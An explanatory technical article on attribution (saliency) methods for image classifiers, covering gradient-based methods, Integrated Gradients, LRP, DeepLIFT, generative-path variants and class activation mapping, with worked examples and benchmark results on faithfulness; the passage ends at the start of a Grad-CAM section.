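# Attribution methods for image classifiers, and how to test them without human labels

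## Image classifiers, heatmaps and what it means for a heatmap to be right

An attribution method explains one prediction of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "pneumonia". It takes the classifier, one image and one class, and returns an array that gives each pixel or region a score for its part in the prediction. Software usually displays the array as a colour overlay on the image, so it is commonly called a heatmap. "Attribution map" and "saliency map" mean the same thing in most papers, though some authors use "saliency map" only for one early method.

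*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts these maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. In medical imaging, for example, the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found 76 uses of an explanation method, and 36 of them were Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for convolutional networks. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM.

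It is much harder to establish whether the maps are right. Training sets a network's weights using many labelled images. Nobody decides which pixels the network will rely on, so there is no known answer to check a heatmap against.

### From pixels to probabilities

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates the dominance of CNNs in computer vision to roughly 2012–2020. Since 2021, transformers, an architecture first built for language, have taken over much of the field.

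The lecture's running example is a colour image 32 pixels on a side. The network receives it as a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A filter is a smaller block of learned weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 overlapping pairs of numbers, adds the products and a constant, and stores the result. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1), so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of activations, called its feature map. High values mark where the image resembles the filter's pattern.

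Six filters produce six feature maps. The network sets the negative values in these maps to zero, which makes its output a nonlinear function of the pixels. Each filter in the next layer then runs over all six maps at once. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a particular angle or to opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters.

At some point the network has to turn maps into a decision. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) lays out how ResNet-50, a standard CNN, does this. Its last convolutional layer yields 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. The network averages each map down to a single number and then computes 1,000 weighted sums of those averages, one for each class. Each sum is a logit, the raw score for a class, which one can read as the amount of evidence for it. A function called softmax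 then turns the logits $h_1, \dots, h_k$ into probabilities, as in the lecture notes UC Berkeley's *Softmax regression*:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(h_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(h_j)}$$

Two heatmaps of the same image can differ solely because one explains the logit of a class and the other explains its probability. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second logit falls to −2, the first probability rises to 0.98, although the first logit has not changed. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the logit of "dog". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, defines attribution over the logit. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability in its evaluation formulas.

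### Attribution maps, signs and baselines

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition that most later work essentially follows. The input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the network produces one score per class. Someone picks a target class $c$, usually the correct one for the image. The attribution method returns numbers $R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N$, where $R^c_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the score of class $c$. Arranged in the shape of the image, these numbers form the attribution map, which differs between target classes even for the same image.

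The scores in this definition are signed. A positive score, conventionally shown in red, means that the feature raised the target score, and a negative one, shown in blue, means that it lowered it. Many methods discard this information. An early method takes the absolute value of the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel but not in which direction. Grad-CAM and its relatives set negative values to zero. Domeniconi and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before they evaluate it, so that a larger value means a more important pixel. An unsigned map shows where the evidence is but does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

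A contribution also needs something to compare with. To say what a pixel added, one has to say what the image would have been without it, and an image has no natural way of lacking a pixel. The stand-in for absence is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: all zeros, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, a blurred copy of the image. Even "all zeros" is ambiguous, since zero means black if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and means the average colour if the software has first subtracted the mean. Many methods aim for a property called completeness, which ties the scores to the baseline $x'$:

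$$\sum_i R^c_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

In words, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

### A classifier with four pixels

To illustrate these definitions, suppose an image has four pixels and the classifier computes a single logit, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + 0x_4$. The output is 2 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0).

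| Pixel | Weight | Output when this pixel alone goes to 0 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The contributions 2, 1, −1 and 0 sum to the output, 2. The third pixel's contribution is negative, meaning that removing the pixel raises the score. A map of absolute values would show 2, 1, 1 and 0, hiding that the second and third pixels have opposite effects on the score.

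The common methods agree here. Occlusion, which covers one pixel at a time and records the drop in the output, reproduces the table. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same numbers, because the gradient of a linear function is its list of weights. Integrated Gradients does too, because it averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the image, and a linear function's gradient is constant. Ancona and colleagues proved that these three methods, along with ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, agree on any linear model. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) extends the proof to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but not to Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation.

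Agreement of this kind still depends on a shared baseline. If 1 stands for white and the baseline is an all-white image, the input equals the baseline and every contribution is zero. The input of ones also obscures the difference between gradients and contributions, which Ancona and colleagues illustrate with a financial example. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, 10 against 1.05, so the next dollar should go there. The first investment contributed more to the final sum, 105,000 dollars against 10,000. Both rankings are correct, and a heatmap of raw gradients shows the ranking by gradient.

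Real networks are nonlinear, so the effect of one pixel can depend on the values of others. When it does, the methods give different heatmaps, and more than one can be defensible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People call a heatmap good in two different senses, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The paper is about language models, but its terms are now used for images too. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap more concretely as one that identifies all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

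Domeniconi and colleagues use an imagined case to show how much a faithful heatmap can differ from one that looks right to a user. A network has to decide whether an X-ray contains a tumour, and every tumour image in the training data happens to have a small cross at the bottom, so the network will learn to classify by the cross. A faithful heatmap then has to highlight the cross, and a user who expects it to highlight the tumour will mark it as wrong. Worse, the same user would approve of an unfaithful heatmap that happened to cover the tumour, and would miss the fault in the network. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all. Their example is a judge who trusts such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

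Marks like the cross also occur in real data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained CNNs the way published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with X-rays of sick and healthy patients coming from separate sources. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the patient is which. These markers differed in style between the sources.

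A radiologist would have called those maps wrong, so the team checked them with an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the input. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is good evidence that the maps were right about the markers. It is weaker evidence that the maps showed everything the networks relied on, which is the other half of the definition.

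*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, tests separately whether a heatmap is faithful and whether the classifier uses the lesion. To test faithfulness, the audit replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest, then those that it ranks lowest, and compares how far the classifier's score drops. To test use of the lesion, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop with that from filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast. A classifier can fail the second test while its heatmap passes the first, as in the example of the cross.

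Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means there will always be some input where it fails. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task.

### Shortcuts, and what people use heatmaps for

The cross is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the class. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, including networks that recognise cows by the grass under them and a pneumonia classifier that detected a hospital's metal token on the scan. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where each shape appeared only in certain corners. Shape, size and position all separated the classes, so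 testing on similar images could not show which of them the network used. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal shortcuts, and finding them is one of the main reasons to draw heatmaps. In medicine, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks on photographs of skin, the patient's position in COVID-19 images, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The drain is there because a doctor has already found and treated the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network whose AUROC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one) was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

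Other users want reassurance about a single prediction. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of checking that a "healthy" diagnosis is based on relevant clinical information. They add that in the sciences, an explanation may point to a relationship nobody had noticed. Outside medicine, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses heatmaps to check whether a network focuses on the hand. It also tests these maps by deleting the highlighted pixels to see whether the prediction collapses.

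*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, counts among the weaknesses of heatmaps that they may highlight regions which correlate with the label but are not valid evidence of disease. If the network relies on those regions, the heatmap is correct and the weakness is in the network. Ancona and colleagues say that attribution methods are hard to evaluate because one cannot tell from a strange-looking map alone whether the model or the method is wrong.

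### Three things called human labels

Proposals to test heatmaps "without human labels" can mean several things, because people supply three kinds of information that go by that name.

A classifier normally needs class labels for training, such as "positive" for an X-ray or "cow" for a photograph. These labels identify what an image shows, but not where in the image the evidence lies.

Hand-drawn boxes or masks do mark where the object is. An annotator outlines the cow or the lesion, and the evaluator measures how well the heatmap overlaps with the outline. As *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* describes, this kind of comparison can examine whether a model's activation coincides with the region of interest. The outline records where a person locates the object, so in the case of the cross it would surround the tumour. *Assessing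 Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) accordingly reports agreement with annotated structure and faithfulness as separate scores.

Human ratings come last, when a user or clinician looks at the finished heatmap and judges how accurate or informative it is. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the usability of explanations for clinicians depends on things like the colour palette, which has nothing to do with what the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep both ratings and human-provided answers out of any test of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation.

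In a label-free benchmark, nobody draws boxes, marks relevant pixels or rates heatmaps. The correct answers come from the program that made the images or from how the model responds when the images are changed. The benchmark may still use class labels. People assign these to photographs, but for computer-made images, such as the geometric shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues, the program sets the class when it draws the image.

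## Attribution by tracing the output back to the pixels

One family of attribution methods starts from the score of the target class and works back through the layers to the pixels. These methods adapt backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to compute the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse order and multiplies their derivatives together by the chain rule. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and the same procedure gives the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel.

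Several of the methods differ only in how they treat the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which sets negative values to zero. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the backward signal unchanged if its input was positive when the network processed the image, and blocks the signal otherwise.

### The plain gradient and saturation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A CNN is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its class score:

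$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ replaces the weights. It has three values per pixel, one for each colour, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. The map is unsigned, has the full resolution of the image, and takes one backward pass to compute. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but the pixel may still contribute little to the score, as the investment example showed.

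Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, although they had trained their network only on class labels. Their error was a respectable 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method was trained for localisation. This error measures whether the map covers the object, so the result is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

The gradient also fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

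$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Only x differs between them, so x must account for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and attributes none of the rise to x.

This is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs, where the output stops changing once the inputs add up to more than 1. If both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for both. Setting either one to zero also leaves the output unchanged, so covering one part of an image at a time can miss the same evidence that the gradient misses.

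### Input×Gradient

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives an estimate of contribution:

$$R^c_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The map is signed and takes one backward pass to compute. Its baseline is zero, even if the user never chose one. The product does not solve the saturation problem, because the score in that example is 2 × 0 = 0.

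Thresholds cause a different error. For example, suppose a ReLU outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and zero otherwise. At x = 9.9, Input×Gradient gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the score for x jumps to 10.1 and the constant term gets −10.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the multiplication can also turn a black-and-white edge in the image into an edge in the map, even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

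### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to people. They took an image and a copy with a tiny amount of noise, and followed the gradient of one pixel along the line between the two. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the gradient changed a great deal. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

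$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. Because there was no ground truth, the team judged the maps by eye, both to choose these settings and to compare SmoothGrad with other methods on 200 images. These judgments are good evidence that the maps are easier to read, but they don't show whether the maps are more faithful because, as the team acknowledges, a network might really rely on pixels scattered across the image.

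The name SmoothGrad may also be misleading. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a later analysis by Seo and colleagues, who concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. The averaging also does little about saturation. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would bring x below 1 in about 0.6% of the copies, giving an average gradient of about 0.006.

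### Guided Backpropagation and its edges

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to get sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep in the network. It changes one rule. If $a$ is the input that a ReLU received in the forward pass and $s$ is the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass, the ReLU passes down

$$s' = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } s > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

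Ordinary backpropagation applies only the first condition. The second condition removes the signal from units that lower the score, so the map can miss evidence against the class. The result is no longer a gradient, as the paper notes. Like the gradient, it is zero on saturated inputs.

The maps show crisp outlines of the animal or object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that these outlines come from the image and have little to do with the classifier's decision.

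1. Take a small CNN with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. All weights are random, with an average of zero, so the network knows nothing about any class.
2. For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that fired on that patch, each multiplied by a weight that connects it to the target class.
3. A filter fires only if it correlates positively with the patch. The filters are otherwise random, so when one averages many that fired, their differences cancel and the average resembles the patch.
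4. In the plain gradient, the multipliers are positive about as often as negative, so the sum cancels and leaves noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones, and the sum becomes roughly the average in step 3, in other words a copy of the patch.
5. Overlapping patches combine into an approximate copy of the image. The positive multipliers have the same average for every class, so the copy is the same whichever class one asks about.
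6. In a trained CNN, the filters of the first layer mostly detect edges. Patches without an edge activate few of them and drop out of the map. What remains is a drawing of the edges in the image, which deeper layers thin out further.

The smaller the filters, the fewer step 3 needs to average over. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights are enough for an accurate copy. In their experiments, a CNN with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 units, each of which takes in the whole image.

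The mathematical argument is strongest for random networks. For trained ones, the claim that the class hardly matters relies on the observation that in VGG-16, a standard CNN, the weights feeding different units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution. Experiments on the trained VGG-16 do support the claim, though. When the team altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat, the plain gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two random classes also changed the gradient map far more than the Guided Backpropagation map.

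### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as "relevance" that passes backward through the network. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) assigns all of it to the output unit, and each unit then divides its share among the units that feed it, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same in every layer.

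Suppose unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$. Its input to $j$ is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all inputs to $j$ plus a constant, the bias $b_j$. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these inputs:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If a unit with no bias has relevance 1 and receives 3 and −2.9, the inputs get relevance 30 and −29. These shares are large because each input is divided by the sum of the inputs, which is only 0.1. The ε-rule (ε-LRP) reduces the shares by adding a small number ε to this denominator. With ε = 0.1 the shares are 15 and −14.5, but these add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. The αβ-rule instead divides the relevance among the positive and negative inputs separately, then multiplies the positive inputs' shares by α and the negative inputs'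 shares by β, where α and β must add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the two inputs get 2 and −1.

Biases also absorb relevance. In the saturation example, the whole output of 1 at x = 2 comes from the constant 1 in the formula, so the constant gets all the relevance and x gets none. The ε-rule cannot deal with saturation on ReLU networks, because there it is equivalent to Input×Gradient, as Ancona and colleagues proved, although Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that do. Shrikumar and colleagues had shown the reason for the equivalence in 2016. When one chains the basic rule over several layers, the denominator at each layer cancels against the activation in the layer above, leaving only the input times the product of the weights.

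Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, so the label "LRP" doesn't fully describe how a heatmap was computed. To reproduce the heatmap, a reader needs the rule used for each layer and the values of ε, α and β.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in its current form in 2017, compares two passes through the network, one with the image and one with a reference image (their word for the baseline). Each unit then has a difference Δ between its two activations. The contributions of the inputs to a unit $t$ have to add up to that unit's difference:

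$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Dividing a contribution by the input's difference gives a multiplier, $m = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough to compute them. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets it to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturation example, x rose by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and the score of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The rule also works in the threshold example, where an input of 10.1 with a reference of 0 gets a score of 0.1.

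The Rescale rule can give misleading scores when inputs act together. Suppose a network returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with references of 0. Rescale gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, even though setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. The RevealCancel rule gives each input 0.5, because it handles positive and negative changes separately and averages over the two orders in which they could occur.

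Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods by erasing up to 20% of the pixels of a handwritten digit, starting with those whose scores most favoured the original digit over another, such as 8 over 6. Erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the prediction most. They also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences in which they had planted two short patterns, so they knew where the evidence was. When the label required both patterns, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave one of them no positive score. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this.

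A further weakness is that DeepLIFT can give two different maps for the same function. Here are two ways to write one function of two non-negative inputs, simplified from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ return 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT with Rescale gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP fails in the same way, but this depends on the version of LRP. With the bias in the denominator, as in Bach and colleagues' formula, the basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both $f$ and $g$.

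### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts at the baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the image $x$ and averages the gradient on the way. It then multiplies the average by the distance that each pixel travelled:

$$R^c_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, x increases from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

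This equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0) = 1, as completeness requires. Completeness holds because the output at the end of a path equals the output at the start plus all the small changes along the way. The method assigns each small change to the pixels that caused it, so the attributions add up to the total change. The plain gradient is the slope at the end of the path only, which is 0 in this example.

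Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and using more steps if they do not.

They arrived at the method by way of axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. They had found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the side effects of editing the image. These are the main axioms:

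| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If image and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same map |
| Linearity | The map for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline |
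| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the image and in the baseline, get equal scores |

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that linearity matters for ensembles because several networks may vote on a prediction with different weights.

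The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation violate sensitivity, and DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies all six properties. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that add up gradients along some path always satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry.

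This result is weaker than it sounds, because averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are one such average. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

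In their paper, the scores did reveal a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms of the same molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours. When the team investigated, they found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of their bonds.

### What the baseline and the path change

The axioms don't determine the baseline, and the scores depend heavily on it. In the saturation example, x = 2 scores 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5. All three scores satisfy completeness, because each equals the change in output between its baseline and the input.

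Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a black ski mask gets zero attribution even if the network recognises the image by the mask. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects.

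The path affects the scores when features interact. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature a score of 1/2. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The scores sum to 1 on both paths. If a function only adds up the separate effects of its features, every path gives the same scores.

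### Do paths from generative models help?

Images halfway between black and a photograph are unnaturally dark copies of the photograph. Some researchers argue that these images are out of distribution and that the network's gradients are unreliable on them. They have replaced the straight line from black to the photograph with paths from generative models that turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. Running such a model in reverse on a photograph yields the noise that would produce it, and the steps in between form a curved path.

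Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether this is worth the trouble. They write any path as

$$\gamma(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0$$

The first two terms are the straight line from the baseline to the image, and $\xi_t$ is the deviation from it. Switching from a black baseline to a generative path replaces the baseline with noise and the straight line with a curve. The new baseline changes the sum of the scores, while the curve only changes how that sum is divided among the pixels. However, a pixel that leaves its baseline value and returns to it along the curve can get a non-zero score.

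They also point out a problem with a theoretical argument that some of this work makes for such paths. The argument relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. With the usual squared-distance cost, the optimal paths are straight lines, so the argument supports only ordinary Integrated Gradients with a different baseline.

Kavak and Wachinger compared fifteen methods on nine metrics, using three datasets (ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Oxford Flowers-102) and two architectures (the CNN ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2). Five metrics measure faithfulness, three measure overlap with the outline of the object, and one measures how much the map changes with the target class. For the generative paths, they used a flow-matching model, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model, whose paths curve more. They then removed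 one component at a time. Each comparison consists of 48 statistical tests, one for each metric in each combination of dataset and architecture, except that the overlap metrics are left out for Flowers-102 because it has no object outlines.

| Simpler version against fuller version | Generative model | Simpler better | No difference detected | Fuller better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against curved path, same noise | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
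| | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Another image's noise against the image's own, both on a straight line | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Plain random noise on a straight line against the full generative method | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

The diffusion model's curves clearly made the maps worse. The flow model's results were mixed. Its curve won slightly more tests than the straight line, including all six on one faithfulness metric, but lost all six on sensitivity to the class. The comparison with random noise is the most useful in practice, because noise needs no generative model and, on the whole, did at least as well as either model for the same number of gradient evaluations.

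The average scores for some of the methods are below. Deletion tracks the predicted probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion tracks it as they are added back. The pointing game measures how often the top pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares the maps for two different classes, and a value near 1 means the map barely depends on the class.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
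|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Guided Backpropagation (ResNet-50 only) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Flow path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
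| Integrated Gradients, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Guided Backpropagation's class similarity of 0.98 fits Nie and colleagues' account, though the method still finds the object most of the time. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline satisfies all the axioms above but does worse than Input×Gradient on both deletion and insertion. The test may exaggerate the black baseline's weakness because it replaces removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which is closer to the centre of the noise than to black. This would not affect the comparison between random noise and generative paths, since both start from noise.

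Kavak and Wachinger did not run the generative methods that build paths in a compressed representation of the image. They also left out two recent diffusion methods, DDPath and DiffIG, which they criticise without testing. DDPath has no official code, and its published algorithm loses completeness. DiffIG trains its path guidance on the same metric it reports, and in its own experiments it keeps 96–99% of the best score with the guidance switched off.

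Averaging over 16 noise baselines ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. It takes 1,600 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 100 for a single path. With the same number of evaluations, averaging 16 random paths from one noise baseline did significantly worse in 40 of 48 tests and better in one.

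## Attribution from feature maps and from covering parts of the image

The methods described so far trace the class score back to the pixels. Class activation methods stop earlier, at the feature maps of a convolutional layer, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Most of these don't need access to the network's internals.

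### Class activation mapping

Many other CNNs compute their logits as ResNet-50 does, as weighted sums of feature-map averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this structure to divide the logit among positions. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $w^c_k$ the weight that connects this map to class $c$, and $Z$ the number of cells in a map. Apart from a constant, the logit is

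$$f_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The two sides add the same numbers in a different order. The sum in brackets is the class activation map (CAM), which has one value per cell. The average of these values is the logit, so the method is exact up to this point.

Enlarging the map is the approximate step, because it treats each cell of the feature map as a place in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a "huge leap of trust", though a reasonable one, since convolutions keep information roughly in place. But a cell also responds to the area around its own square of the image. Every layer widens that area, and in a deep network it may cover most of the picture. A cell over the grass can therefore carry evidence from the cow standing next to it.

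CAM also requires that only averaging and one linear layer follow the feature maps. To use it on networks such as VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1–2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM

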